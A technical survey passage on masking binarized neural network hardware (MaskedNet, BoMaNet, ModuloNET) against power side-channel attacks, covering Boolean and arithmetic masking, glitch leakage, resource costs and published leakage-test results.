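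| Sum of the pair | Possible values of sum − R | Chance that the 4s digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1/4 |
| −2 | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 3/4 |

A share of 3 or 4 can only come from a pair of +1s. Dubey and colleagues noted that the sign bit of these shares leaks, and relied on the WDDL in the adder tree to protect it. But the bit next to the sign bit, the 4s place in four-bit binary, also leaks, and WDDL doesn't protect it.

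The first layer has the same weakness after its first addition. The sum of two nine-bit shares has ten bits, and WDDL protects only the tenth. If both weights are +1, the ninth bit is 0 about 75% of the time when the two pixels add up to 384, but only 25% of the time when they add up to 128. Hiding the sign bit therefore removes only part of the first-order leak.

At the output, MaskedNet has to find the largest of ten scores, each still split into two arithmetic shares. To compare a₁ + a₂ with b₁ + b₂, it rearranges the inequality:

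a₁ + a₂ ≥ b₁ + b₂ exactly when (a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁) ≥ 0

Suppose one score is 12, with shares 40 and −28, and the other is 9, with shares −15 and 24. The chip computes 40 − 24 = 16 and −28 + 15 = −13. Each difference mixes shares of different scores, so neither reveals a score. The chip then reuses the masked sign function to find that 16 and −13 have a positive total, so the first score is larger.

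### How the design was broken

Dubey and colleagues tested MaskedNet on an evaluation board with very little noise. They first switched off the random number generator, which removes the protection, to check that their attacks worked. They then switched it back on.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| First-order attack, masking off | Succeeded after about 200 traces |
| First-order attack, masking on | Failed with 100,000 traces |
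| Second-order attack on the activation function, masking on | Succeeded after about 3,700 traces |
| Comparison of traces by sign bit | Found a difference after about 40,000 traces |

According to the abstract, attacking the unprotected network takes 200 traces, but that attack probably targeted the activation function, which leaks strongly. The first-order attack on the unprotected adder tree needed about 45,000 traces to recover weights, more than the second-order attack on a different part of the masked design.

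The second-order attack used squared readings, which work when the chip handles both shares at the same moment, as it does in the chain of look-up tables. The adder tree handles them in separate passes, so an attacker there would have to combine readings from two moments. The designers ran the attack partly to show that 100,000 traces were enough for the first-order test. The attack shows that their equipment could detect leakage at the activation function, but it doesn't rule out weaker first-order leaks elsewhere, and the 40,000-trace result confirms that one exists. Their plots of first-order attacks cover the second stage of the adder tree, one activation, and one output, but not the tables that convert Boolean shares to arithmetic ones.

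Dubey and colleagues tested the balanced sign bit by sorting the traces by the bit's true value. An attacker doesn't normally know this value because it depends on the random number r, but the attacker can choose black and white pixels. With a white pixel (a = 255), a − r is never negative, and with a black pixel (a = 0), it is negative unless r is also 0. Because r then has almost no effect on the sign, the attacker can sort the traces nearly as well as the designers did. Dubey and colleagues did not try to recover weights this way. *BoMaNet*, a later paper (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020), called the earlier design "partially masked" and put its first-order security at 40,000 traces.

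The noise level determines which of the two weaknesses matters more. The designers expected every attack to need more traces on an ordinary device than on the test board. Noise hampers second-order attacks more than first-order ones. By the rule given earlier, the sign bit would become the easier target once the noise was a little over three times as strong as on the test board.

Neither figure is much of an obstacle. At 24 MHz, one masked inference takes about 0.3 milliseconds, so the chip can run 40,000 of them in about 12 seconds, although recording the traces takes longer.

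The costs of this protection were moderate. Flip-flops in the table are one-bit registers.

| | Unmasked | Masked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles per inference | 3,192 | 7,248 | 2.27 |
| LUTs | 20,296 | 55,508 | 2.73 |
| Flip-flops | 18,733 | 33,290 | 1.78 |
| Memory blocks | 81 | 111 | 1.37 |

The abstract of *MaskedNet* gives increases of 2.8 times in latency and 2.3 times in area, which don't match these figures. It appears to have swapped the two numbers. In their survey, Méndez Real and Salvador follow the detailed results and report that latency roughly doubles. Most of the extra cycles come from running the adder tree twice. The additional LUTs mainly mask the activation function and convert the shares, while the extra registers and memory hold random numbers, the first set of sums and a second copy of every activation.

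### Weights left whole

MaskedNet splits the inputs and activations into shares, but not the secret weights it is meant to protect. This makes sense against CPA, because masking the input removes the part of each product that the attacker knows. It should also stop the profiled attack by Fillo and colleagues in its published form. They classified each trace by the number of 1 bits in the product of a weight and a known input. In MaskedNet, the weight multiplies r or a − r, and the attacker knows neither.

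But the whole weight still travels from memory to the adder tree or the XNOR gate at the same moment in every inference. An attacker can average thousands of traces, which removes most of the noise and evens out the effect of the random shares. The average still includes the power that the weights draw. CPA can't use this signal because it doesn't vary with the input, and TVLA can't detect it because the weights stay the same throughout the test. An attacker who has profiled an identical board with known weights could compare the averages with that profile.

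Ordinary integers make such a profile more informative. The random share r lies between 0 and 255, so w × r has the same sign as the weight on every run unless r is 0. WDDL makes that sign harder to see. However, the sum of two weighted random shares averages 255 if both weights are +1, 0 if they differ and −255 if both are −1, so the bits in ordinary adders behave differently for different weights. With modular arithmetic, −r is as evenly spread as r, and this leak disappears, though the leak from loading a whole weight would remain. Dubey and colleagues later adapted the training and inference of a BNN to modular arithmetic in *ModuloNET*.

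It is unclear how easily an attacker could exploit these leaks. MaskedNet uses hundreds of weights in the same clock cycle, so an averaged trace mixes their effects and might reveal little more than how many of them are +1. A chip that handles one weight at a time would be more exposed. Dubey and colleagues did not test several relevant methods, including template attacks, deep learning and horizontal attacks, which combine many moments within a single trace. *BoMaNet* excludes attackers who read the weights off the bus, but that exclusion doesn't cover the power a chip draws when it uses a weight.

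The alternative is to split the weights too. Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022), in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, do this with modular arithmetic, and their network never reassembles a weight. Multiplication then becomes harder because every share of the input has to meet every share of the weight:

(x₀ + x₁)(w₀ + w₁) = x₀w₀ + x₀w₁ + x₁w₀ + x₁w₁

An input of 5 can be split into shares 200 and 61, and a weight of 3 into shares 100 and 159, all modulo 256. Multiplying each input share by each weight share gives 32, 56, 212 and 227, which add up to 527, or 15 after wrapping. The chip must do four multiplications where MaskedNet's approach needs two. It must also add a random number before combining the products, so that no partial sum reveals the input or the weight.

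In the hidden layers of a BNN, the multiplication itself would cost almost nothing extra. XNOR lets the chip handle the shares separately even when both operands are split:

(a₁ ⊕ a₂) XNOR (w₁ ⊕ w₂) = (a₁ XNOR w₁) ⊕ (a₂ ⊕ w₂)

The larger overhead would come from storing and refreshing the weights. If their shares never changed, an attacker could average traces and profile each share separately, just as with an unmasked weight. Athanasiou and colleagues therefore refresh the masks on the parameters at every inference. MaskedNet has about 2.9 million weights, so giving each one a fresh random bit would take roughly 400 random bits per clock cycle, and the hardware would also have to write the new shares back to memory.

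In BoMaNet, Dubey and colleagues instead masked the sign bit along with the rest of each sum by replacing integer addition with Boolean logic. However, the chip still uses the whole, unsplit weight to choose between a pixel and its negative.

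## Boolean masking and the problem of glitches

BoMaNet gives each of the 20 bits in a running sum, including the sign bit, its own random mask, so the sign of a share no longer reveals anything.

Addition is the hard part of Boolean masking. In an earlier example, 200 and 199 were the Boolean shares of 15. Suppose 90 and 91 are the shares of 1. Adding the first shares gives 290, and so does adding the second shares. The exclusive-or (XOR) of 290 with itself is 0, but 15 + 1 is 16. The error comes from the carries, which depend on the real bits and not on either share alone. Designers therefore write addition as a series of XOR and AND operations on single bits, and mask each operation.

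### Masking XOR and AND

A chip can add binary numbers the way people do on paper, one column at a time from the right. In each column, a circuit called a full adder takes one bit from each number, a and b, and the carry c from the previous column. It produces a sum bit S and a new carry C:

S = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

C = ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca

Here ab means a AND b. The carry has to be 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1. If exactly two are 1, only one of the products is 1, so the XOR is 1. If all three are 1, all three products are 1, and their XOR is also 1.

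The sum bit is easy to mask. One circuit computes a₀ ⊕ b₀ ⊕ c₀ from the first shares and another computes a₁ ⊕ b₁ ⊕ c₁ from the second shares. The two circuits have no wires in common, and the XOR of their outputs is S.

AND doesn't separate in this way, because every share of a has to meet every share of b:

(a₀ ⊕ a₁)(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

Each product on its own is harmless, but combining them is not. An obvious way to get two output shares is to put the first two products in one share and the last two in the other. As Kumar S.V., Balasch and colleagues point out in *Low-Cost First-Order Secure Boolean Masking in Glitchy Hardware*, the first share is then

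a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b

A wire carrying a₀b is always 0 when b is 0, and is 1 half the time when b is 1. Its average power therefore depends on b, so a first-order attack works.

Elena Trichina's solution, from 2003, adds a fresh random bit r. Her masked AND gate has the output shares

c₀ = r

c₁ = (((r ⊕ a₀b₀) ⊕ a₀b₁) ⊕ a₁b₁) ⊕ a₁b₀

XORing the shares cancels the two r's and leaves ab. For example, let a = 1 with shares 1 and 0, b = 1 with shares 0 and 1, and r = 1. The four products are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so c₁ starts at 1 and becomes 1, 0, 0 and 0 as each product is XORed in. Since c₀ = 1, XORing it with the final c₁ gives 1, which equals ab.

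The brackets are essential because they put r first. Every partial result is then the XOR of some value with a random bit, so it is random too. If the chip combined a₀b₀ with a₀b₁ before adding r, it would produce a₀b again.

### What a late signal does

A program can carry out the steps in the right order. In a hardware circuit, all the gates are active at once, and each reacts whenever one of its inputs changes, so the order depends on how quickly the signals travel.

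Suppose r is late, and its wire still holds a 0 when the products a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ arrive. Until r arrives, the second XOR gate in the chain outputs a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b. Whenever a₀ is 1, this glitch equals the secret bit b.

An old random bit on the wire wouldn't help. Power depends mostly on whether a wire flips, and whether the output flips when the products arrive doesn't depend on the old bit. The table shows this for a₀ = 1 by counting how often the second gate's output flips before r arrives, assuming that both products were 0 beforehand.

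| b₀ | b₁ | Secret b | Flips if the products arrive separately | Flips if they arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the products arrive separately, the average is one flip for either value of b. If they arrive together, the average is 0 for b = 0 and 1 for b = 1, because two simultaneous changes at the inputs of an XOR gate cancel out. Mangard and Schramm, in *Pinpointing the Side-Channel Leakage of Masked AES Hardware Implementations*, traced the leakage of masked AND gates to this effect. They simulated all 1,024 possible changes of a gate's five inputs and counted the flips on every wire. The four products leaked nothing, and the entire leak came from changes that cancelled out at the XOR gates. They also placed and wired several such circuits repeatedly, and every version leaked.

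Earlier security arguments left out glitches by assuming that each gate switches at most once per clock cycle. Mangard, Popp and Gammel (2005), in *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates*, showed that masked AND gates can leak secrets when that assumption fails. When all five inputs of a masked AND gate arrived together and its output switched only once, its average energy use was the same for both values of each secret. When one input arrived before or after the other four, the energy depended on a secret in all ten possible cases. Masked XOR gates remained safe. In two simple simulations of real gate designs, including Trichina's, masking reduced the signal available to an attacker by only a little more than half, which adding noise could achieve for less money.

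Glitches also made masking vulnerable on a real chip. For *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations*, Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald manufactured a chip with one unmasked and two masked versions of the AES cipher. They simulated the circuits to find the average number of flips for each input, and used those averages as the leakage model for a first-order attack. The attack needed 25,000 measurements to recover part of the key from the unmasked version, and 30,000 and 130,000 from the masked ones. When they repeated a simulation without signal delays, which removed the glitches, the number of flips no longer depended on the data.

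That attack required the detailed circuit plan, which an attacker may not have. Mangard and Schramm succeeded without it, using about 30,000 measurements. They predicted only that the masked circuit would use less power when its real input was 0. A second-order attack on the same chip failed with a million measurements, so glitches were a much more serious weakness there than the use of only two shares.

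### Registers between the gates

BoMaNet keeps Trichina's gate but puts flip-flops in front of the XOR gates. The chip first computes r ⊕ a₀b₀ and stores the result. In the next clock cycle, the second XOR gate receives this bit and a stored copy of a₀b₁. The gate never receives a₀b₀ without its mask, so it can't output a₀b. The chip XORs in the later products the same way, one per cycle.

Dubey and colleagues left out the flip-flops only at the first XOR gate. If r arrives late at this gate, the gate briefly outputs a₀b₀, which depends on only one share of each secret and so reveals neither. The complete masked AND takes four clock cycles, whereas an ordinary AND gate takes a small fraction of one.

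The registers are a practical fix that the 2021 paper supports with measurements rather than a proof. The paper acknowledges that other masked gates offer stronger guarantees with more overhead, and suggests using domain-oriented masking to store only the signals that could reveal a secret.

A masked AND gate can also use far fewer resources. Kumar S.V. and colleagues started from a gate that needs no fresh random bit and tested all 24 orders in which its four input shares could arrive, using half a million traces for each. The gate leaked when a share of the first secret arrived last, but not when a share of the second did, so delaying one share of the second secret with a single flip-flop is enough to prevent the leak. A DES cipher built this way showed no first-order leakage in 50 million traces.

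However, the chip has to reset this gate between uses, which would be awkward in an adder that takes new numbers every cycle. A version that replaces the flip-flop with longer signal paths needs no reset, but a cipher built from it showed leakage after about 15 million traces. The designer also has to add new masks in some places, because the gate's output is not independent of its inputs.

### From a gate to an adder

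A masked full adder contains three of Trichina's gates, one for each product in the carry. If the gates output the shares d₀ and d₁, e₀ and e₁, and f₀ and f₁, the shares of the carry are

C₀ = d₀ ⊕ e₀ ⊕ f₀ and C₁ = d₁ ⊕ e₁ ⊕ f₁

BoMaNet uses a ripple-carry adder, a chain of 20 full adders that each take five clock cycles. Each full adder needs the carry from the one before it, so a complete addition takes 20 × 5 = 100 cycles. Registers between the full adders let the chain start a new addition every cycle while earlier ones are still in progress.

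For the 2021 version, Dubey and colleagues masked a faster circuit, the Kogge-Stone adder, which works out the carries in parallel. It begins with two bits for each column:

g = ab and p = a ⊕ b

A column generates a carry by itself if g is 1, and passes on a carry from the right if p is 1. In 5 + 3, or 0101 + 0011, the first column from the right generates a carry and the next two pass it on. The carry reaches the fourth column, so the sum is 1000, or 8.

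The adder then joins neighbouring groups of columns. A joined group generates a carry if its left half does, or if its right half does and the left half passes it on:

G = G_left ⊕ P_left G_right

P = P_left P_right

The groups double in width at each step, from 1 column to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the last step covers all 20. A carry therefore depends on six levels of masked ANDs, one to find the g bits and five to join the groups, compared with 20 levels in the ripple-carry adder. This cuts the addition time from 100 cycles to about 30.

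The faster adder needs more gates. This structure implies about 160 masked ANDs for a 20-bit Kogge-Stone adder, compared with 60 in the ripple-carry adder. Each masked AND needs a fresh random bit every cycle.

Once the adder works on Boolean shares, the activation function takes almost no computation. The neuron's output is +1 unless its total is negative, so the chip takes the two shares of the sign bit and inverts one. MaskedNet needed a chain of 19 look-up tables to find the same bit.

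The output layer uses the adder to subtract each new score from the highest score so far. If the sign bit of the difference is 1, the new score is higher, and a masked selector replaces both the highest score and its class number. The chip keeps all these values in shares throughout the comparison.

### Keeping the adder busy

The long delay is a serious problem because a neuron keeps a running sum. Each addition takes 101 cycles, including one to store the result, and the chip can't add the next pixel until it has that result. A first-layer neuron with 784 inputs would therefore need 79,184 cycles. Dubey and colleagues call this a 784-fold slowdown, but an ordinary adder needs 784 cycles for the same neuron, so the slowdown would be 101-fold.

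The design avoids delays by cycling through 101 neurons. The adder processes the first pixel for neuron 1, then for neuron 2, and so on up to neuron 101. By then the first sum for neuron 1 is ready, and the adder can start on the second pixel. The adder never has to wait as long as the number of neurons in the layer is a multiple of 101, which is why each hidden layer has 1,010 neurons.

The output layer has only ten neurons, so most of the adder's time there is wasted. Each of the layer's 1,010 inputs takes 101 cycles instead of 10, which adds about 92,000 cycles to an inference of 2.85 million. That accounts for nearly all of the 3% increase in latency.

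To work on many neurons at once, the chip has to hold 101 partial sums, each with two shares of 20 bits, which takes 4,040 flip-flops. It also needs logic to select the right sum in every cycle. With the Kogge-Stone adder, space for 32 sums is enough.

| | Unmasked | Ripple-carry | Kogge-Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles per inference | 2.85 million | 2.94 million | 2.94 million |
| LUTs | 1,833 | 9,818 | 8,724 |
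| Flip-flops | 1,125 | 7,709 | 7,483 |
| LUTs for holding partial sums | – | 5,486 | 1,792 |
| LUTs for random numbers | – | 1,188 | 3,112 |
| LUTs for the adder | – | 929 | 1,572 |

The last three figures in the Kogge-Stone column come from a version that also shuffles the order of the neurons, which adds only 16 LUTs. In the ripple-carry design, the masked adder uses less than a tenth of the logic, and more than half of the logic hides the adder's delay. The faster Kogge-Stone adder cuts that delay-hiding logic by about 3,700 LUTs but adds back more than half of that number elsewhere, mainly because it needs more random numbers.

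Dubey and colleagues report that LUTs increase 5.4 times in the first design and 4.7 times in the second. The original BoMaNet abstract reports 3.5% more latency and 5.9 times the area, and *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) repeats these figures. The area figure counts LUTs and flip-flops together for the ripple-carry design, so it is consistent with that design's LUT figure.

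The faster adder didn't reduce the number of cycles. Less time is wasted in the output layer, but the Kogge-Stone network has 1,023 neurons in each hidden layer instead of 1,010, and the extra work cancels out the saving. All these ratios also depend on the unusually small baseline, an unprotected network that does everything with a single adder.

### What the measurements found

The ripple-carry design leaked throughout the inference when its random number generators were switched off. A test using 2 million traces found no first-order leakage in the hidden layers or the output layer when they were on. This is far better than MaskedNet, whose sign bit showed leakage after 40,000 traces.

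This test was not very sensitive to glitches, however, because the oscilloscope took only about five samples per clock cycle (125 million per second, with the chip running at 24 MHz). For the Kogge-Stone design, Dubey and colleagues slowed the chip to 1.5 MHz and took 500 million samples per second, more than 300 per cycle, partly to capture glitches better. They again found no leakage in the hidden-layer computations or the output layer, but they measured only two short parts of the inference. They therefore did not run the more sensitive test on the whole inference of either design.

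Both designs leaked in the first layer, where the chip loads the unmasked pixels, one every 101 cycles in the ripple-carry version. Dubey and colleagues discount this leakage because the pixels aren't secret. A masked multiplexer uses the weight to choose between the pixel and its negative, and masks the result with fresh random bits, so the product of weight and pixel should never appear unmasked.

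The paper's explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. If a glitch in the multiplexer briefly exposed the product of a weight and a pixel, the high scores from the pixels themselves could hide that leak. The first layer is also where an attacker would begin, but the paper reports no attempt to recover its weights from the masked designs.

The second-order leak in Trichina's gate, described earlier, appeared within 500,000 traces because 32 copies of the gate made the signal 32 times stronger. By the σ⁴ rule for two shares, detecting the leak from a single gate on the same board might take up to a million times as many traces. An attacker could need fewer than that, because one weight affects many gates at once.

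The smaller gate mentioned earlier, which began to leak after about 270,000 traces in a test of a full adder, puts the whole masked AND into one look-up table (LUT). It fits because Trichina's formula has only five inputs. Without registers in between, the gate is faster and the chip has fewer partial sums to store. The whole design shrank by a factor of 2.7 in LUTs and 3 in flip-flops, which makes it only about twice as large as the unprotected network. The gate leaks because the five signals reach the table at different times, so its output can briefly depend on an unmasked value. Kumar S.V. and colleagues saw similar leakage on the same family of FPGAs when they put their own masked AND directly into LUTs.

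These results also cast doubt on MaskedNet's activation function, which relied on look-up tables acting as indivisible steps. MaskedNet reported no first-order leak there, but it tested only 100,000 traces, too few to reveal a leak as weak as the one in the look-up-table adder.

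## Networks rebuilt on modular arithmetic, and leakage caused by heat

BoMaNet keeps the network's usual arithmetic but needs a large, slow masked adder. ModuloNET, which Dubey and colleagues published in 2022, instead uses modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number, the modulus. The shares therefore have no sign bit to leak, and the chip can go back to arithmetic masking, which needs fewer resources.

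### Sums that wrap round

ModuloNET's modulus K is 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The chip keeps only the lowest 15 bits of every sum, so 30,000 + 5,000 gives 2,232. To mask a pixel p, it draws a 15-bit random number r and splits p into the shares r and p − r, modulo K. If p is 50 and r is 20,000, the shares are 20,000 and 12,818, which add up to 32,818, or 50 modulo K. If the weight is −1, the chip negates both shares, which become 12,768 and 19,950. Their sum is 32,718, which represents −50.

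As in the earlier modulo-256 example, every value of a share is equally likely, so its top bit reveals nothing about the weight. The chip can therefore add up each set of shares in an ordinary adder. Like MaskedNet, ModuloNET does not split the weights into shares. Dubey and colleagues accept this as a weakness against attackers who build a profile from known weights.

Negative totals now appear as large positive numbers. Totals from 0 to 16,383 stay as they are, and totals from −16,384 to −1 become 16,384 to 32,767. The activation function for a wrapped total z is therefore a threshold at half the modulus:

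output = +1 if z < K/2, and −1 if z ≥ K/2

Since z ≥ K/2 exactly when its top bit is 1, the chip only has to invert that bit.

Ordinary processors already store negative numbers this way, so the change is smaller than it sounds. MaskedNet made its adders wide enough that no share could overflow, whereas ModuloNET lets the shares overflow as long as the true total stays between −16,384 and 16,383.

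### How large the modulus has to be

A total outside that range wraps to the wrong side of the threshold and can flip the neuron's output. ModuloNET stores pixels as numbers from −128 to 127, so 784 of them could in principle add up to about 100,000. Totals in a trained network are usually much smaller. Dubey and colleagues tried a range of moduli on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

| Modulus | 2¹³ | 2¹⁴ | 2¹⁵ | 2¹⁶ | 2¹⁷ |
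|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 35.86% | 1.50% | 1.23% | 1.23% | 1.24% |

With a modulus of 2¹⁵, the network classified 98.77% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.04% for an ordinary BNN. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 88.60% to 87.83%. The loss on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was also under one percentage point. Wrapping probably causes little of the loss on MNIST, because a modulus four times as large doesn't reduce the error. These figures come from software networks larger than the ones the team put on a chip.

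The right modulus depends on the data. A designer chooses it from training images, so a device that later processes very different images could produce totals outside the range the modulus allows.

Batch normalisation, a step that most BNNs apply between the sum and the activation, also had to change. It rescales a neuron's total y to ψy + φ, where ψ and φ are fractions learned in training, and a chip can't easily multiply wrapped shares by fractions. But a binary activation needs only the sign of the result. If ψ is positive,

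ψy + φ ≥ 0 exactly when y + φ/ψ ≥ 0

so the designer can add φ/ψ to the neuron's bias, round it to a whole number and leave out the rescaling. With ψ = 0.5 and φ = −3, for example, the bias falls by 6. The team restricted training so that ψ was never negative.

### Finding the sign and the winning class

At the end of a neuron's sum, the chip holds two shares and needs the top bit of their total. Suppose the shares are 20,000 and 12,938, whose total wraps around to 170. Their top bits are 1 and 0, which on their own would indicate a negative total. But the lower 14 bits add up to 16,554, which is more than 16,383, so a 1 carries into the top position. This makes the top bit 0, and the neuron correctly outputs +1.

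ModuloNET finds this carry with part of a Kogge-Stone adder, the parallel circuit used in the faster version of BoMaNet. It omits the parts needed only for the lower bits of the sum. The gates take bits from both shares as input, which would combine the shares, so the chip first splits every bit of each share into two Boolean shares with a fresh random bit.

Wrapping can also make the output layer pick the wrong class. If three classes score 12, −3 and 9, the chip stores 12, 32,765 and 9, and a simple search for the largest number would pick the class that scored −3. ModuloNET therefore searches twice. The first search covers only stored values below K/2 and finds 12. If every score is negative, the second search takes the largest stored value, which belongs to the score closest to zero.

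The second search seems avoidable. Adding K/2 to every score, modulo K, turns 12, −3 and 9 into 16,396, 16,381 and 16,393, and puts all scores in the right order. On Boolean shares, this only requires inverting the top bit of one share.

### Domain-oriented masking

ModuloNET replaces the Trichina gate with domain-oriented masking (DOM), which Hannes Gross, Stefan Mangard and Thomas Korak introduced in 2016. The idea is to divide a circuit into two halves, called domains, and let each half handle only one share of each secret. In a masked AND, however, the products a₀b₁ and a₁b₀ cross between the halves. A DOM gate adds the same random bit r to both crossing products and stores the results in registers before using them:

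c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ [a₀b₁ ⊕ r]

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ [a₁b₀ ⊕ r]

The square brackets mark the registers. With the values from the Trichina example (a = 1 with shares 1 and 0, b = 1 with shares 0 and 1, and r = 1), c₀ is 0 and c₁ is 1. Their XOR is 1, the correct product.

If r arrives late, the wire before the register briefly carries a₀b₁, which contains only one share of each secret and so reveals neither. A glitch-extended probe on c₀ can read a₀, b₀ and the stored bit a₀b₁ ⊕ r, which is random regardless of b₁. The gate therefore needs only one register stage, while BoMaNet's gate takes four clock cycles. As mentioned earlier, however, it also needs independent inputs and an extra register at its output. OpenTitan, Google's open-source security chip, uses the same style of masking.

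### Converting between kinds of share

The activation function outputs two one-bit Boolean shares, but the next layer's adders need 15-bit arithmetic shares. ModuloNET first extends both Boolean shares to 15 bits with the same 14 random bits, which cancel out in the XOR. A converter based on a circuit by Jovan Golić then calculates the matching arithmetic share.

For example, with 4 bits instead of 15, suppose an activation of 1 has the shares 0 and 1, and the random bits are 101. The lengthened shares are 1010 and 1011, which are 10 and 11 in decimal. The converter keeps 11 and replaces 10 with 6, because 6 + 11 = 17, which is 1 modulo 16.

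Dubey and colleagues proved ModuloNET's adders, activation function and output-layer circuits secure against glitch-extended probes. For the converters, they proved only that no single wire reveals the secret when there are no glitches. Mehta and colleagues, who rebuilt the design from its published description because the code was not available, found a first-order leak within 100,000 traces. They checked the individual modules with VERICA, a program that looks for such flaws, and found that the Boolean-to-arithmetic converter passed the ordinary probing test but failed the glitch-extended one.

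Mehta and colleagues traced the leak to the order of two steps. The design stored the one-bit shares in memory and lengthened them only after reading them back. When they lengthened the shares before storing them, a test with 2 million traces found no leak. This takes more memory, since each stored share grows from 1 bit to 15. They suspect that the original chip already avoided the problem, because tests of that chip had found no leak there.

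### Size, speed and test results

The table compares ModuloNET with the original 2020 BoMaNet and an unprotected network. The last two rows are for a small convolutional network, which slides the same few weights across an image.

| Design | LUTs | Flip-flops | Clock cycles | Random bits per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1,833 | 1,125 | 2,913,294 | 0 |
| BoMaNet | 9,833 | 7,624 | 2,938,286 | 73 |
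| ModuloNET | 5,635 | 5,009 | 2,914,134 | 96 |
| Convolutional, unprotected | 3,517 | 1,223 | 160,986 | 0 |
| Convolutional, masked | 6,583 | 5,070 | 161,847 | 96 |

ModuloNET uses about 43% fewer LUTs and 34% fewer flip-flops than BoMaNet. The abstract gives the same figures, but the paper's list of contributions swaps them. ModuloNET uses about 35% fewer LUTs than the later Kogge-Stone version of BoMaNet.

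Most of the saving comes from the running sum. Dubey and colleagues estimate that a Boolean-masked adder for 15-bit numbers would take 716 LUTs and 788 flip-flops, while ModuloNET needs only a second ordinary adder, which takes 5 to 10 LUTs. An ordinary adder also finishes in one clock cycle, so ModuloNET, unlike BoMaNet, doesn't have to keep dozens of partial sums in progress while it waits for an addition to finish. The converters, the activation function and the output layer offset part of this saving. They also need a lot of randomness, so ModuloNET uses more random bits per cycle than BoMaNet even though its adders need fewer.

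In the convolutional network, masking less than doubles the number of LUTs, partly because the unprotected version already contains a lot of control logic that needs no masking. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window of a layer's output. When every value is −1 or +1, the result is +1 if any value in the window is +1. This is a logical OR, which the chip builds from a masked AND and some inverters.

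For the leakage tests, the team slowed the chip to 1.5 MHz so that the oscilloscope could take 83 samples per clock cycle. At that speed, one inference of the full network takes 1.9 seconds and recording 2 million would take about 44 days, so they tested a version with 64 neurons in each hidden layer. They found no first-order leakage in a million traces with a fixed input and a million with random inputs, or in 10 million traces of a short, randomly chosen part of the inference.

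The first layer needed a separate test because, in BoMaNet, leakage from loading the pixels could have hidden a leak from the weights. ModuloNET tested a version that computes and stores all the pixel shares in advance, and found no leak while it multiplied them by the weights. This is better evidence than BoMaNet had, but the normal version makes the shares during the calculation. Unless a register separates that step from the multiplication, a random number that arrives late could cause a glitch that briefly lets the unmasked pixel be multiplied by the weight. Neither the proof nor the test rules this out, because the proof assumes that the attacker can't probe this circuit and the test version can't produce the glitch.

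### Masking one layer at a time

ModuloNET's circuit is fixed, so changing the number of layers requires altering the hardware. In the 2023 co-design mentioned earlier, Dubey and colleagues put a similar masked unit beside a small processor that uses RISC-V, a free and open instruction set. A programmer describes the network in C, with one function call per layer. These calls use five new processor instructions that start the masked unit and pass it the location of the weights. The whole system uses 4,797 LUTs and 3,981 flip-flops, including 1,400 LUTs and 649 flip-flops for the processor.

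Each call also switches masking on or off for its layer. A masked layer sends one set of shares through each of two multiply-accumulate units. When masking is off, the units split the work, one taking the even-numbered inputs and the other the odd-numbered ones. The small test network takes 4,997 clock cycles without masking and 10,150 with it. Masking causes almost no slowdown in ModuloNET because the unprotected version there has only one adder, while the unprotected version here makes good use of a second.

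The switch between modes creates a risk because the chip adds the two units' results in unmasked mode, and doing so in masked mode would reveal the neuron's total. If the signal for masked mode arrived slightly late, the chip could briefly combine the two shares, so the design stores the results in registers before they reach that step. In tests with a million traces per group, the hidden and output layers exceeded the leakage threshold only where masking was off. The CPA attack described earlier likewise succeeded only on the unmasked version.

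Dubey and colleagues offer two reasons for leaving some layers unmasked. Cipher designers sometimes mask only the first and last rounds, which are the easiest to attack. Many companies also start from a public network and retrain only some of its layers, so the other layers contain no secrets. The *ModuloNET* paper had rejected the first argument, on the grounds that attacks on deeper steps keep improving.

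The second argument is sound when the retrained layers come last, as they usually do, but it is weaker if an unmasked layer follows a secret one. To run the unmasked layer, the chip recombines the shares of the secret layer's outputs. An attacker who could read these outputs from the power signal would learn whether each secret neuron's total was positive. The attacker could then choose an image that puts a neuron close to its threshold, change one pixel at a time, and work out the weights by seeing when the sign flips. The team didn't try such an attack, though two of the configurations they tested had an unmasked layer after a masked one. A cautious designer would keep masking on for every layer after the first secret one.

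They also sketched a version for networks with 8-bit weights and activations. ReLU, modulo K, becomes

ReLU(x) = x if x < K/2, and 0 if x ≥ K/2

In binary, this means a masked AND of each lower bit of x with the inverse of x's top bit. The chip therefore has to convert the whole total to Boolean shares, whereas a BNN needs only the top bit. Max-pooling then requires a masked comparison and a masked selection for each value in the window. The paper reports no circuit size, speed or leakage test for this version. It also leaves out scaling each total back down to 8 bits for the next layer, a step most 8-bit networks need.

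### Residues without random shares

Modular arithmetic alone doesn't protect a network. *Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks* (Morshedzadeh, Hajimohammadali and Jahanian, 2025) uses a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several moduli. With the paper's moduli of 1,023, 1,024 and 1,025, the number 2,025 becomes 1,002, 1,001 and 1,000. The chip adds and multiplies the three remainders in separate channels, then a reverse converter circuit turns the results back into one ordinary number. Three moduli of this size can represent about a billion numbers.

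They used this system for the first layer of the convolutional network LeNet-5 on an FPGA. CPA needed 20,000 traces to find a weight in the unprotected version. The table gives the results for the protected version.

| Point of attack | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| After the reverse converter | 40,000 |
| Channel for modulus 1,024 | 60,000 |
| Channels for 1,023 and 1,025 | No success with 150,000 |

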